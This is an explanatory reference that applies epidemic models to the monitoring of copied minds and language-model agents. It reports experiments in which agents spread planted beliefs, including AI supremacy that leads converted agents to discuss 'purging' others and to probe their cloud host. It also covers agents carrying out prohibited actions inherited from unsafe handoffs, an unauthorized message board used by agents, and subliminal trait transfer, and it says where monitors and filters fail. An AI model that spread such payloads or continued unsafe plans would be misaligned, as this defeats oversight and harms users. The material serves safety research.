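# Sentinel surveillance and ring containment as models for monitoring populations of copied minds

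## What do epidemics and copied minds have in common?

Public health services use sentinel surveillance and ring containment against infectious disease because they cannot examine everybody all the time. In sentinel surveillance, a service picks a small number of clinics, animals or places, watches them more closely than everything else, and treats what it finds there as early warning about the rest. In ring containment, health workers find the contacts of each known case, and the contacts of those contacts, and vaccinate or isolate them to stop the disease from spreading further.

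A population of copied minds might need something similar. A copied mind is a digital mind that runs as many copies at once, perhaps thousands or millions, that start out identical. Every copy inherits the original's flaws, and the copies may also exchange messages, so one can pick up a failure from another. Language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans and acts through software tools, already run this way, and the experimental evidence about failing copies comes from them. Digital versions of human beings do not exist, so whatever the evidence suggests about them is inference.

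### What copies share and what they pick up

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky imagines a computer simulation of a specific person. The simulated person lives in a virtual environment and reacts to virtual hunger or a virtual inbox as the original would. He assumes that digital people would be conscious and have human rights, and would differ from us mainly in how easy they would be to copy, speed up or slow down. A digital person could copy herself hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem, keep the copy that did best, and copy that one many more times. Whoever controls the environment could also reset a whole community, including its people, to an earlier state.

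Much of this picture comes from *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about a world of brain emulations. Karnofsky finds the book overly specific in places and doubts that a real world of digital people would look much like it. To make a brain emulation, engineers would scan one particular brain to record its cells and connections, then build a computer model that processes signals the same way.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) is mostly about what such minds could fairly claim from us, but two of its observations matter for disease control. First, digital minds can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is spare hardware, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. Second, an operator who deletes a mind can immediately replace it with a fully grown copy of the latest version. Epidemiologists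 can usually treat a human population as roughly constant during a fast outbreak, but a population of copies could double or turn over completely before the outbreak ended.

We can fairly easily separate what copies of a language-model agent share from what each one acquires. The copies share their weights, the numbers fixed in training. Each copy gathers its own context, which is the text of its current session and any memory notes and files it keeps. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, by the public health researchers Jiang and Colditz (2026), uses this distinction in a study design where the agent takes the place of the person and the underlying model takes the place of the person's genes.

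A brain emulation would probably blur the distinction, because the scan would carry the original's memories and temperament in the same simulated tissue, and later experience would keep altering that tissue. The distinction also shifts whenever somebody makes a new copy. If a digital person picks up a bad habit on Monday and her employer makes a thousand copies of her on Tuesday, a habit that was hers alone becomes part of what a thousand minds have in common. An employer who routinely kept the best copy and multiplied it would spread that copy's acquired habits in the same way each time.

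### Isolated failures, contagious failures and shared defects

An isolated failure is confined to one copy. Jiang and Colditz gave 106 agents, built on nine models, the same 20 analytical tasks. Two agents with the same model could still get different results on the same task, with one right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. If each answer had been independently wrong with a probability of 30%, the study's overall error rate, about 42% of pairs would have split this way (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The copies therefore agreed much more often than chance would predict, no doubt partly because some tasks are hard for almost any agent.

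A contagious failure passes from one copy to another through messages, files or shared memory. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six coding agents a prompt that instilled a devotion to whales and an urge to spread it. In one run, the other agents, which had been assigned to write code, took up the subject, started a "cetacean acoustic preservation project" and wrote it into their memory files.

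Copied minds can share a defect without passing it to one another, because every copy may have it from the start or receive it in the same update. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, describe a hypothetical case in which someone with an exact copy of a digital mind experiments on it until he finds a psychological weakness and perfects an attack. He could then use that attack on the entire "copy clan", even if its members had never communicated.

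A single episode can involve an isolated failure, contagion and a shared defect. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between originating an unsafe strategy and adopting one. An agent that almost never invents a forbidden shortcut may still readily follow one when another agent's work presents it as the established plan. In that case, the first failure is an isolated event, its spread is contagion, and the readiness to follow may be a defect that every copy shares.

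The kinds are harder to tell apart after the fact than to define. OpenAI's agents converged on an unauthorized message board during the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Wu and colleagues list possible explanations, including a hidden channel between sessions, task inputs that the agents had in common, and independent discovery. The convergence alone fits any of them. Epidemiologists have the same trouble with food poisoning, which can look contagious until they check when people fell ill and whom they had met. The equivalent check on copies would need records of which copies received information from which others (a contact graph) and which copies came from which (a lineage).

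### The basic vocabulary of epidemics

A case is a person, or here a copy, who meets a stated set of criteria, called the case definition. The choice of definition can change a study's result. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as infected only if a language model, grading the agent's final memory file on a scale from 0 to 3, gave it a 3. They chose this rule because the alternatives they tried, such as questioning agents afterwards, gave noisy results. But an agent that talked about whales for the whole session and wrote nothing down would not count. In one condition DeepSeek V3.2 failed to write to its memory file, which the researchers attributed mainly to limited ability, so a low count can't be assumed to show that agents resisted infection.

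Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition at a given moment. Incidence is the rate at which new cases appear over a period. *Cowpox* (2025), an experiment on agents that all query the same vision-language model, uses two similar measures, the share of agents currently infected and the share infected at least once so far. Epidemiologists would call the second cumulative incidence. The two shares can differ widely. If every copy catches a failure but recovers within minutes, cumulative incidence reaches 100% while prevalence may never rise above a few percent.

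Both figures need a denominator. In a second study, Jiang and Colditz had 200 agents work through 18 tasks each and counted how often an agent "probed", for example by looking outside its task folder or trying something that the environment blocked. Probing occurred in 18% of the 3,600 tasks, and 36% of the agents did it at least once. Incident reports alone could not have provided either percentage, because they leave out the agents that worked without incident.

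In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues make a related criticism of public AI incident databases, whose counts mix the true rate of harm with the scale of deployment, reporting delays and press attention. They tried to infer the phases of an "epidemic" of self-driving car incidents from one such database and compared the result with California's mandatory reports. Agreement was close to chance (a kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although experts who read the same data could identify boundaries between phases that the statistical analysis did not detect.

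Calculating a rate also requires a suitable measure of time. Jiang and Colditz measure an agent's working life in completed tasks, since a fast model does more in an hour than a slow one. If digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human brains, as Shulman and Bostrom think likely, the problem would be far worse, and a weekly case count would be close to useless.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes. If R is 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight. If R is 0.5, a cluster of eight leads to four, then two, then one, and the outbreak dies out. R describes a disease in a particular population, and it depends on how often hosts meet, how easily they catch the disease and how long they stay infectious.

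The standard model that connects these quantities is the susceptible-infected-recovered model, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. It sorts a population of N hosts into S who can still catch the disease, I who have it, and the remainder, who have recovered and are immune. The number of infected hosts changes as follows:

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

Here β is the number of contacts per unit of time in which an infected host would pass the disease to a susceptible one, and γ is the rate at which infected hosts recover. The first term is the rate of new infections and the second is the rate of recoveries, so the outbreak grows as long as their ratio, R = βS/(γN), is above 1. If a failed copy would infect one other copy every two hours and stays failed for four hours, R is about 2 at the start, when nearly every copy is susceptible. Once half of the population is immune,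 R is down to 1 and the outbreak can no longer grow.

Copies fit the "recovered" group badly. Wu and colleagues, who adapt epidemic models to agents, do not require an agent that has corrected itself to be immune afterwards. Returning a copy to a checkpoint, a saved earlier state, could be worse, because the restored copy has no memory of the failure and is as vulnerable to it as before. If recovered hosts become susceptible again, an outbreak may not die out. In the simplest version of that model, prevalence settles at 1 − 1/R, where R is the starting reproduction number, so an R of 2 would leave half of the copies infected at any given time. The versions with and without immunity both assume that every host is equally likely to meet every other, which is false of agents that work in teams.

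### Which parts of the comparison hold?

| In an epidemic | In a copy population | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Host | One running copy | Doubtful: copies can split and merge |
| Pathogen | A goal, belief or unfinished plan that a copy adopts and passes on | Doubtful: a copy may reword it on the way, and a shared defect has no pathogen |
| Contact | A message, shared file, common memory or network connection | Good, if somebody knows all the channels |
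| Symptom | A forbidden action, or a memory entry that meets the case definition | Doubtful: a copy may carry the material without acting on it |
| Vaccine | A warning in the copy's instructions, or a change to its weights | Doubtful: nobody knows how broad or lasting the protection is |
| Quarantine | Pausing an exposed copy or cutting its channels | Good for present agents, doubtful if the copy is a person |

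Every rate depends on counting hosts, and it is hard to say what counts as one host when minds can be copied. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which approaches the problem from liability law, observes that AIs can copy, split, merge, swarm and vanish, and that even today a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances based on several models. If an exposed copy merges with an unexposed one, it is unclear whether the result is one contact or two. Shulman and Bostrom leave open the deeper question of whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. Surveillance doesn't need to answer that question, as long as it counts running copies and applies the same rule throughout.

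Computers can log messages, whereas no health service can log handshakes, so contact looks like the easiest part of the comparison. Channels that nobody meant to build are harder to monitor. Wu and colleagues showed that data could pass over a default network connection between two supposedly separate containers, the sealed compartments in which a coding agent's commands run.

The comparison has to allow for carriers that show no symptoms. In *Cowpox*, an agent counts as a carrier if its stored album contains a sample of the "virus", whether or not it retrieves the sample. A monitor that looks only at behaviour would miss such an agent until it acted on the sample.

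The vaccine entry has some experimental support, because Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection against the mind viruses they had bred. In *Agent-Native Immune System*, a largely conceptual design, Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026) distinguish "vaccines" that consist of rules and prompts from those that alter the model's internal workings. They expect the second kind to resist attack better but to be harder to engineer. A change to the weights could reach every copy at once, which no human vaccination campaign can do. It would also spread by the same route as a faulty update, so a bad vaccine could give every copy the same defect.

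Quarantine is simple when a copy is software that its operator may pause at will. But if, as Karnofsky assumes, digital people would be conscious and have rights, then pausing ten thousand of them on suspicion would be mass detention, and it would have to be justified by the same standard as human quarantine.

### Has anyone proposed this for digital minds?

Parts of this idea have already been published. *AI Immune System (AIS)*, a design proposal on the web, has agents watch one another and report anomalies to "Local Guardians" that can isolate a process immediately. It also includes a component for tracking lineage. *Cowpox* places between 0 and 16 protective agents in a population and measures how the infection spreads. Shen and colleagues list quarantine as one possible response of a vaccinated agent and want agents to share vaccines across a network.

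The writing on digital minds has less to offer. The closest idea is a safeguard that Bostrom and Shulman suggest against harmful changes to a mind, in which an earlier saved state of the same mind would observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. This uses one version of a mind to check another, but it is meant to protect the mind from manipulation and does not monitor a wider population for problems.

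Nobody appears to have published a developed proposal for ring containment around a failed copy, or for sentinel copies that specifies which copies to watch, how many, and what to expose them to. A template for either must therefore draw its methods from epidemiology and animal health, its evidence from security experiments on language-model agents, and its account of what a copy population might be like from philosophical work on digital minds.

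## Do failures spread from one copy to another?

Finding the contacts of a failed copy is worthwhile only if copies catch failures from one another. Researchers have made failures pass between language-model agents through stored images, persuasive messages, unfinished work, and text with no visible connection to the failure. In each experiment the researchers planted the first case on purpose, so the results are good evidence that transmission can happen but very little evidence of how often it would start by itself.

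### An early simulation

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one corrupted agent could infect a very large population. The researchers simulated up to one million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts both text and images. In each round the simulation paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair showed the other an image from its memory and asked a question about it. The researchers put a single doctored image into one agent's memory. Within 27 to 31 rounds, nearly every agent carried the image and was producing harmful text.

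Their mathematical description is a version of the epidemic model from the previous section. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier infects a clean partner when it asks the question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round, which happens when newer images push it out of a memory of fixed length. Then:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The infection dies out if β is no more than 2γ, so R is β/(2γ). The 2 is there because an agent asks the question in only half of its rounds. Above that threshold, the time the infection takes to spread grows only with the logarithm of the population. If every exposure infects and no agent recovers, reaching a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than reaching a million. A population a thousand times larger would therefore give its monitors very little extra time.

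The agents in this simulation had no real opportunity to refuse, because the software saved each incoming image and retrieved it later. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that in such attacks the system's architecture does the copying. In their own experiments, introduced in the previous section, a message spread only if an agent read it, accepted it and chose to pass it on.

### Persuasion in a team and along a chain

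In the six-agent coding team, the agent that carried the planted belief could only send messages. The other five had a programming project, and each agent had 30 turns. The researchers looked for messages that would spread by having a language model rewrite candidate messages over several generations and keeping the ones that converted the most agents. They tried two harmless beliefs (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI) and two harmful ones (the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans).

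The harmless beliefs generally spread whichever model the team ran on. The belief in AI supremacy spread in teams of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 agents, but not in teams of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Converted Gemini agents often discussed how to convert or "purge" the remaining ones. They rarely did anything truly harmful, though in one of 20 trials they probed the cloud service that hosted them.

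Most of the conversions in these teams came directly from the first agent. When the researchers let it message only one teammate, who could then message the others, adoption was low because the belief usually got no further than that teammate. Whether converted agents go on to convert others matters for estimating R. If one agent converts five colleagues who then convert nobody, the outbreak ends at six cases.

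Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore built a second experiment to follow the infection through successive hops, from one generation of infected agents to the next. Two agents meet and take ten turns each. The system then wipes their conversations, so an infected agent keeps only what it wrote into its files. These include a "soul file" of standing instructions, which the agent may edit and which the software inserts into its prompt whenever it starts. The system then pairs the infected agent with new agents that have not been exposed. The researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop, divided them among the agents infected at the previous hop, and estimated the probability of infection, p, as the proportion of meetings in which the infection spread.

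If each meeting transmits the infection with probability p, an infected agent that meets n others infects np of them on average, so the infection can grow only if n is greater than 1/p. For example, if one meeting in four transmits it, each infected agent has to meet more than four others. This is equivalent to the condition R > 1, where R = np, and assumes that every agent an infected one meets is still uninfected.

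The table gives the results for four payloads that made agents do something, from writing an advertisement to deleting files. The last column shows the rule applied to the measured rates.

| Where the infected agent kept the material | Share of later cases | Next agent infected | Infected agent failed to pass it on | Next agent did not take it up | Meetings needed for growth (1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
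| Soul file, planted by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% | 1.6 |
| Soul file, written by the agent itself | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% | 1.8 |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% | 5.9 |

Agents that had stored the material in another file mostly overlooked or dismissed it the next time they ran, because it was no longer in their prompt. A case definition based only on whether the material was somewhere in an agent's files would group them with agents whose prompt still contained it, which are about three times as infectious.

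For these payloads, the infection rate fell slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. That is more worrying than a high rate at the first hop, because an infection can spread down a long chain only if it doesn't weaken along the way. However, the payloads had been selected for exactly this property, so the rates describe unusually contagious material.

### Why a message spreads in one place and dies in another

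Beliefs were less stable than actions. Over chains of up to ten hops, many changed until the original ideology had disappeared, partly because agents reworded the message and merged it with the helpful instructions already in their soul files. One message about AI rights lost its position on rights and survived only as a custom of treating the next mind as real. Another began as a claim of American dominance and ended as a remark about the agents' hardware and operating system.

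Infection rates did not always fall as the content faded. In one of the chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues plot, agents kept passing something along at about the same rate while their answers to questions about the original ideology became ordinary again. A case definition based on the first few cases would gradually stop detecting such an outbreak, though the outbreak might also be becoming harmless. Payloads that agents copied word for word drifted much less.

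A monitor might look instead for features that persist when the content changes. Many of the evolved messages shared a vocabulary of resonance, protocols, consciousness and science-fiction "nodes", whatever belief they carried. But most of these themes were about as common in messages the language model wrote before any selection, so they seem to reflect how that model writes. Removing the themes made the harmful messages less effective on average, but some still spread well without them. A filter for this vocabulary would probably catch messages like the ones in the experiment and miss others.

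Susceptibility also varied between models, and not simply with their ability. When the researchers planted an action payload in Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first agent refused it, deleted it from its soul file and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as resistant, but less so when its soul file was blank. GPT-5.4, which had been immune to AI supremacy in the coding team, caught the action payloads about as easily as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Resistance to one message in one setting therefore doesn't show that a model is generally immune.

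Even among copies with the same weights, the spread of infection depended on what each copy was doing. Idle agents without a well-defined role were the easiest to infect. Agents with coding tasks transmitted less, mostly because an infected agent kept working on its project files and failed to pass the message on. A population of copies might therefore have an R below 1 while it is busy and above 1 when the work runs out.

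The method for breeding contagious messages failed, however, when Papadopoulos and colleagues tried it on a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where an infection had to travel through public posts. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts competed for their attention. When a post infected an agent, that agent's reposts were too diluted to infect others. The researchers achieved moderate spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents only by adding ordinary malware, which overwrote the soul file of any agent that ran it. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at this kind of spread but no evidence that any had been very successful.

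Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, which seems right for the systems they tested. They worked mainly with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, partly because those models were easier to infect, and the agents in the chain started with little to do except talk to a stranger. Both choices probably make spread look easier than it would be in ordinary use. But their breeding method was fairly crude, and a determined attacker could combine it with existing techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards.

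### Copies that inherit unfinished work

An agent can continue another agent's failure without adopting new beliefs or goals. Wu and colleagues tested this with RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 simulated workplace tasks such as releasing software, handling patient data and paying refunds. In each task, the agent can look up the relevant rules and then take either a safe action or one specific prohibited action.

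Every model faced each task under three conditions: a legitimate request, a direct request to do the prohibited thing, and a record of work that had already gone wrong. The researchers made these records with a Qwen model modified to weaken its refusals, which looked up the rules and then chose the prohibited action anyway. They froze each record just before that action took effect, presented it to the model being tested as the work so far, and told that model to continue. They counted harm only if a log that the tested model could not alter showed that it then carried out the prohibited action itself.

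| Model | Legitimate request | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Agents that caused harm in 0–5% of normal tasks did so in 40–95% of tasks when they inherited an unsafe trajectory. Three of the four models were also far more likely to take a prohibited action when it was part of an inherited plan than when asked for it directly. GLM-5.3 refused or otherwise avoided 16 of the 20 direct requests, but carried out 11 of the 20 prohibited actions when they were the next step in work already under way.

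Each figure comes from 20 tasks run once each, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Wu and colleagues calculate that zero in 20 would be compatible with a true rate of almost 14%. By their paired test, the difference between direct requests and inherited work could easily be chance for Qwen and might be for GLM-5.3 Flash. Qwen is also the only case in which both agents ran on the same model, which makes it the closest to one copy handing work to another. But it is the least informative case, because that model had weakened refusals and did nearly everything it was asked to do anyway.

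The content of an inherited record seems to matter more than its length. The researchers repeated the test with shortened records that kept about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the earlier agent's output. DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm with any of the shortened records, but did harm in 85% of tasks when the record was complete and ended with the prohibited action fully specified. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in six of 60 cases with shortened records, all among the 22 in which the cut happened to leave a complete action at the end. A complete action may therefore spread harm more readily than an unfinished line of reasoning, although the experiment did not vary the two independently.

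The shortened records also show how easily an investigator could mistake inaction for recovery. DeepSeek V4 Flash did not complete the task safely in any of its 60 harmless cases. It ran out of time in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved. A surveillance system that counted such copies as recovered would overestimate the recovery rate and underestimate R.

Wu and colleagues say that their results do not "demonstrate an autonomous multi-hop outbreak". They supplied both the unsafe work and the handover, and did not track what the second agent passed on to a third. The experiment measures one step in a possible chain, under conditions that favour that step.

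### How one case could become an epidemic

Wu and colleagues adapted the standard epidemic model to connect that step to an outbreak. Their four-stage model applies to sessions, each of which is one copy working with its own context.

An outbreak starts with seeding, when a clean session goes wrong without outside influence. If the chance of this is p for each decision, the chance of at least one seed in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. If a copy goes wrong once in a million decisions on average, a thousand copies that each make a thousand decisions a day have about a 63% chance of producing at least one seed each day. In practice, copies with the same weights and similar prompts would tend to go wrong together, so seeds would probably come in bunches with longer quiet periods between them.

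The second stage is exposure, when another session reads something the failed one produced, such as a message, a file or a half-finished task. A session that could read this material but hasn't is not yet exposed. The third stage is adoption, when the exposed session continues the unsafe plan. Many exposed sessions will never reach this stage.

Recovery ends the infectious period. A session may correct itself, or an operator may isolate or reset it.

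If all sessions run on the same model, the reproduction number is

R = dq

where d is the average number of sessions that a failed session exposes before it recovers, and q is the chance that each of them adopts the failure. Suppose that a failed session hands work to six others per hour and an operator stops it after 20 minutes. Then d is 2. With a q of 0.55, the rate at which GLM-5.3 carried out inherited harm, R would be 1.1 and the outbreak could grow. If the operator needed only 15 minutes, d would fall to 1.5 and R to about 0.83. Each seed would then lead to about six cases in all, itself included, because the expected size of an outbreak that dies out is 1/(1 − R).

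The contact rate in this example is invented, and the value of q is a rough stand-in, since adoption can also mean passing a plan on without carrying it out. Wu and colleagues warn against estimating R from the harm observed in a single handover. They had no contact rates, adoption data or recovery times from a working system, and a real estimate would need all three from the same one.

The equation shows why rare failures are poor evidence of safety. Better training on ordinary tasks may reduce p, which makes seeds less frequent, but leave d and q unchanged. The operator would then see longer periods without trouble, followed by outbreaks as large as before.

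### When operators copy a failed copy

The influenza model of Wu and colleagues has no term for duplication, but an operator might well fork a copy, that is, duplicate it while it is running, together with its memory and unfinished work. If the copy has already failed, the fork starts in the same state. The closest biological comparison is vertical transmission, in which an infection passes from parent to child.

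The following extension is this reference's own, and nobody has tested it. Let f be the average number of forks that an operator makes from a failed copy before it recovers, counting only the forks that remain failed. The new cases from forking simply add to the new cases from contact:

R = dq + f

In an invented population where dq is 0.8 and f is 0.5, R would be 0.8 without forking, and each seed would lead to an average of five cases before the outbreak died out. With forking but no contagion, R would be 0.5 and each seed would lead to an average of two cases. With both, R is 1.3 and the outbreak can grow. The tenth generation after a single seed would contain about 14 cases on average, although an outbreak could still die out early by chance. The operator could bring R back below 1 by reducing f to less than 0.2, without interfering with any messages.

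Growth in the number of failed copies is not the same as growth in their share of the population. If the operator also forks each healthy copy h times over the same period, then early in an outbreak the failed share rises only when

dq + f − h > 1

Suppose the operator in the example forks healthy and failed copies equally often, so h is also 0.5. The left side is then 0.8. The number of failed copies would keep increasing while their share of the population shrank. Both figures would be accurate, but someone who watched only prevalence would think the problem was going away, while someone who watched only the case count would think it was getting out of hand.

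The worst combination is a high f and a low h, which means that operators fork failed copies more often than healthy ones. This could happen without malice if operators fork whichever copy scores best, because a copy that cheated on the measure of success would look like the best one and leave the most descendants.

The effect of forking also depends on what the operator copies. A new session started from a language model's weights lacks the failed copy's memory and plans, so it adds nothing to f. A fork of a running session includes both, much like the inherited records in RogueHandoff-20. In a brain emulation, memory and plans probably could not be separated from the rest of the mind, so the only way to avoid copying them might be to use a checkpoint saved before the failure.

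Investigators who relied only on a contact graph would miss all of these cases. A failed fork may never have received a message from anyone, and its lineage is the record that connects it to its source.

### Traits that pass without a visible message

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a form of transmission that would be even harder to see, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats, then ask it to do something unrelated, such as continuing lists of numbers. They train a second model, the student, on the teacher's answers. When they ask the student about animals, it often turns out to love cats too, even though researchers in experiments of this kind remove every answer that contains anything except numbers.

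Copies of one model seem especially exposed to this. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, that is, the same trained starting weights, but not between models that had started from different random weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the link between loving cats and slightly favoring certain numbers is an accident of one network's internal structure, so only a student with nearly the same structure will pick up the love of cats from the numbers.

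More recent evidence suggests that a shared base helps greatly but is not necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared many pairs of small language models. When teacher and student were the same model, the student's preference rose above that of every untreated control in 97% of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two had different initial weights and had seen their training data in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The effect between unrelated models would often be too small to notice.

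The effect may not be robust even between copies. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting only a small set of numbers added to the model. The effect vanished when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on context. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as during training and in 13% when it had none, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues did obtain transfer with full retraining, but in a much smaller model. The disagreement is unresolved, and subliminal learning may be an unreliable way for failures to spread in practice.

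All of this happens through training, so it could not pass between two copies that only talk to each other. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) looked for a version that could spread through conversation. They arranged six agents in a line, each talking only to its neighbours, and told the first to favour a particular number and spread its enthusiasm. They had chosen the number because it happened to increase that model's preference for a certain animal. After the conversations, they asked every agent for its favourite animal. They excluded runs in which an agent had mentioned the animal by name during the conversations, which were fewer than 1% of the total.

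Agents all along the line favored the animal more than normal, but the effect weakened with each hop. Conversations about randomly chosen numbers also shifted the agents' answers, so only part of the increase came from the hidden association. In a separate test, the same technique could make agents further down the line less truthful on multiple-choice questions. The experiment does not show a self-sustaining infection, because the bias faded along the line and the first agent had instructions to promote its number. But a fading effect can still do damage in a short chain, and most teams of agents are small.

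Weckbecker and colleagues note that these hidden associations are specific to each model. In a mixed group, agents running on other models might adopt the favourite number and pass it on, but they would not acquire the bias towards the animal. In a population of identical copies, every member has the same association. Two copies of one brain emulation might also share private associations, but there is no experimental evidence on this.

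Reading the messages would reveal nothing suspicious in such a case, so monitors would have to examine the copies themselves. The obvious method is to ask them direct questions, but *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait, so a test for the original trait alone can come back negative. If a copy's weights have changed, monitors could more directly examine the change itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying acquired traits from the change in the student's weights, without seeing the data that caused it. That would not work for Weckbecker's agents, whose weights stayed the same.

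## What if every copy fails at once without any spreading?

If everybody in a town drinks from the same poisoned well, many people fall ill without infecting one another. Epidemiologists call this a common-source outbreak. In a propagated outbreak, the disease passes from host to host, as failures did between agents in the previous section.

In a copy population, the equivalent of the well could be a flaw in the original, a faulty update, or something outside the copies that they all rely on. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), which is about groups of agents that vote on decisions, gives corrupted search indexes and shared software tools as examples of the last kind.

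### The shape of the outbreak

Investigators usually start by plotting new cases by when they began, which gives an epidemic curve. A lesson from the CDC, the US public health agency, describes three typical shapes. After a single contaminated meal, cases rise quickly to a peak and then tail off, mostly within one incubation period (the time between exposure and symptoms). If exposure continues, as it did when contaminated peanut butter spread *Salmonella* across the United States in 2008–09, cases rise gradually and may level off. A propagated outbreak, such as measles, tends to produce a series of taller and taller peaks, one incubation period apart.

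Real curves rarely fit these shapes exactly, as the CDC warns, and curves for copies could be even more misleading. An operator who sent a faulty update to ten copies, then a hundred, then a thousand would see successively taller peaks although nothing had spread. Contagion between fast copies could also look like an outbreak from a single poisoned meal. In the simulation by Gu and colleagues, an infection reached nearly all of a million agents in about 30 rounds. If each round took a minute, an hourly chart would show one spike. To see the separate generations, investigators would have to count cases over intervals shorter than the time one copy takes to infect another.

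### Why contact tracing fails

Contact tracing works because the contacts of a case are more likely than other people to become the next cases. When every copy has the same defect, the contacts of a failed copy are no more likely to fail than any other copy. If 10,000 copies receive a bad update and the operator isolates the first one to fail along with its 50 contacts, the other 9,949 still have the defect.

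The reproduction number doesn't help either, because it is zero when no case causes another, even if the whole population fails. An investigator might not notice that contact tracing is pointless, because in a population that exchanges many messages, nearly every failed copy will have been in touch with another failed copy.

The fitting response to a common-source outbreak is to remove the source. A health department closes the well or recalls the food, and an operator can similarly withdraw the update or return every copy to a checkpoint saved before it. If the original mind had the defect before it was copied, there may be no clean checkpoint, in which case the operator would have to repair every copy or replace them all with a different mind.

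### The CrowdStrike update

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software, and it withdrew the update 78 minutes later (*Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2024). Each affected computer got the fault directly from the update, not from another computer. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

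CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the underlying flaw to a version of Falcon released in February, months before the update. That version supplied 20 values to a type of detection rule that was defined as having 21. The early rules of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read it. One of the new rules in July required a particular value there, which made the software read past the end of the data and crash Windows.

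For almost five months, then, every computer with that version had the defect without showing it. CrowdStrike had released four rules of the same type in March and April without trouble, and it cited those successes as one reason for trusting the July rules. But those successes were no evidence about the 21st field, however many machines had run the earlier rules.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on American hospitals by repeatedly scanning their internet services. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. In one set of scans, which checked connections to medical records, outages averaged 6 a day in the two weeks before the update, reached 128 on the day itself, and averaged 10.5 a day in the two weeks after. This pattern resembles the curve of cases from a single contaminated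 meal.

In the same scans, the median outage that day lasted about five hours, much longer than the 78 minutes the update was available. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but staff had to repair the crashed ones by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. An operator of copied minds would face the same delay if failed copies could no longer be repaired remotely.

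Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, but not this kind of rule update. After the outage, it promised to stage these updates too.

### The same average with a different risk

Imagine two populations of 1,000 copies. In one, each copy has an independent 1% chance of failing today. In the other, all the copies share a defect that has a 1% chance of being triggered today, which would make them all fail. The expected number of failures today is ten in both populations (1,000 × 0.01).

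With independent failures, the daily count of failures will nearly always be between 2 and 20. The chance of losing all 1,000 copies on a given day is 0.01 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or 1 in 10^2000. With the shared defect, on average, the count is zero on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 on the other day.

The population with the shared defect has a 74% chance of getting through 30 days without a single failure (0.99^30), so an operator could easily mistake it for the safer one. Each day tests the shared defect only once, so 30 days without a failure count as 30 tests of it, even though the copies have run for a total of 30,000 copy-days.

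Real populations probably lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two copies, which is 0 when they fail independently and 1 when they always fail together, then N copies provide about as much evidence as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a ρ of only 0.1, 1,000 copies are worth about ten. Adding more copies hardly helps, since N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ.

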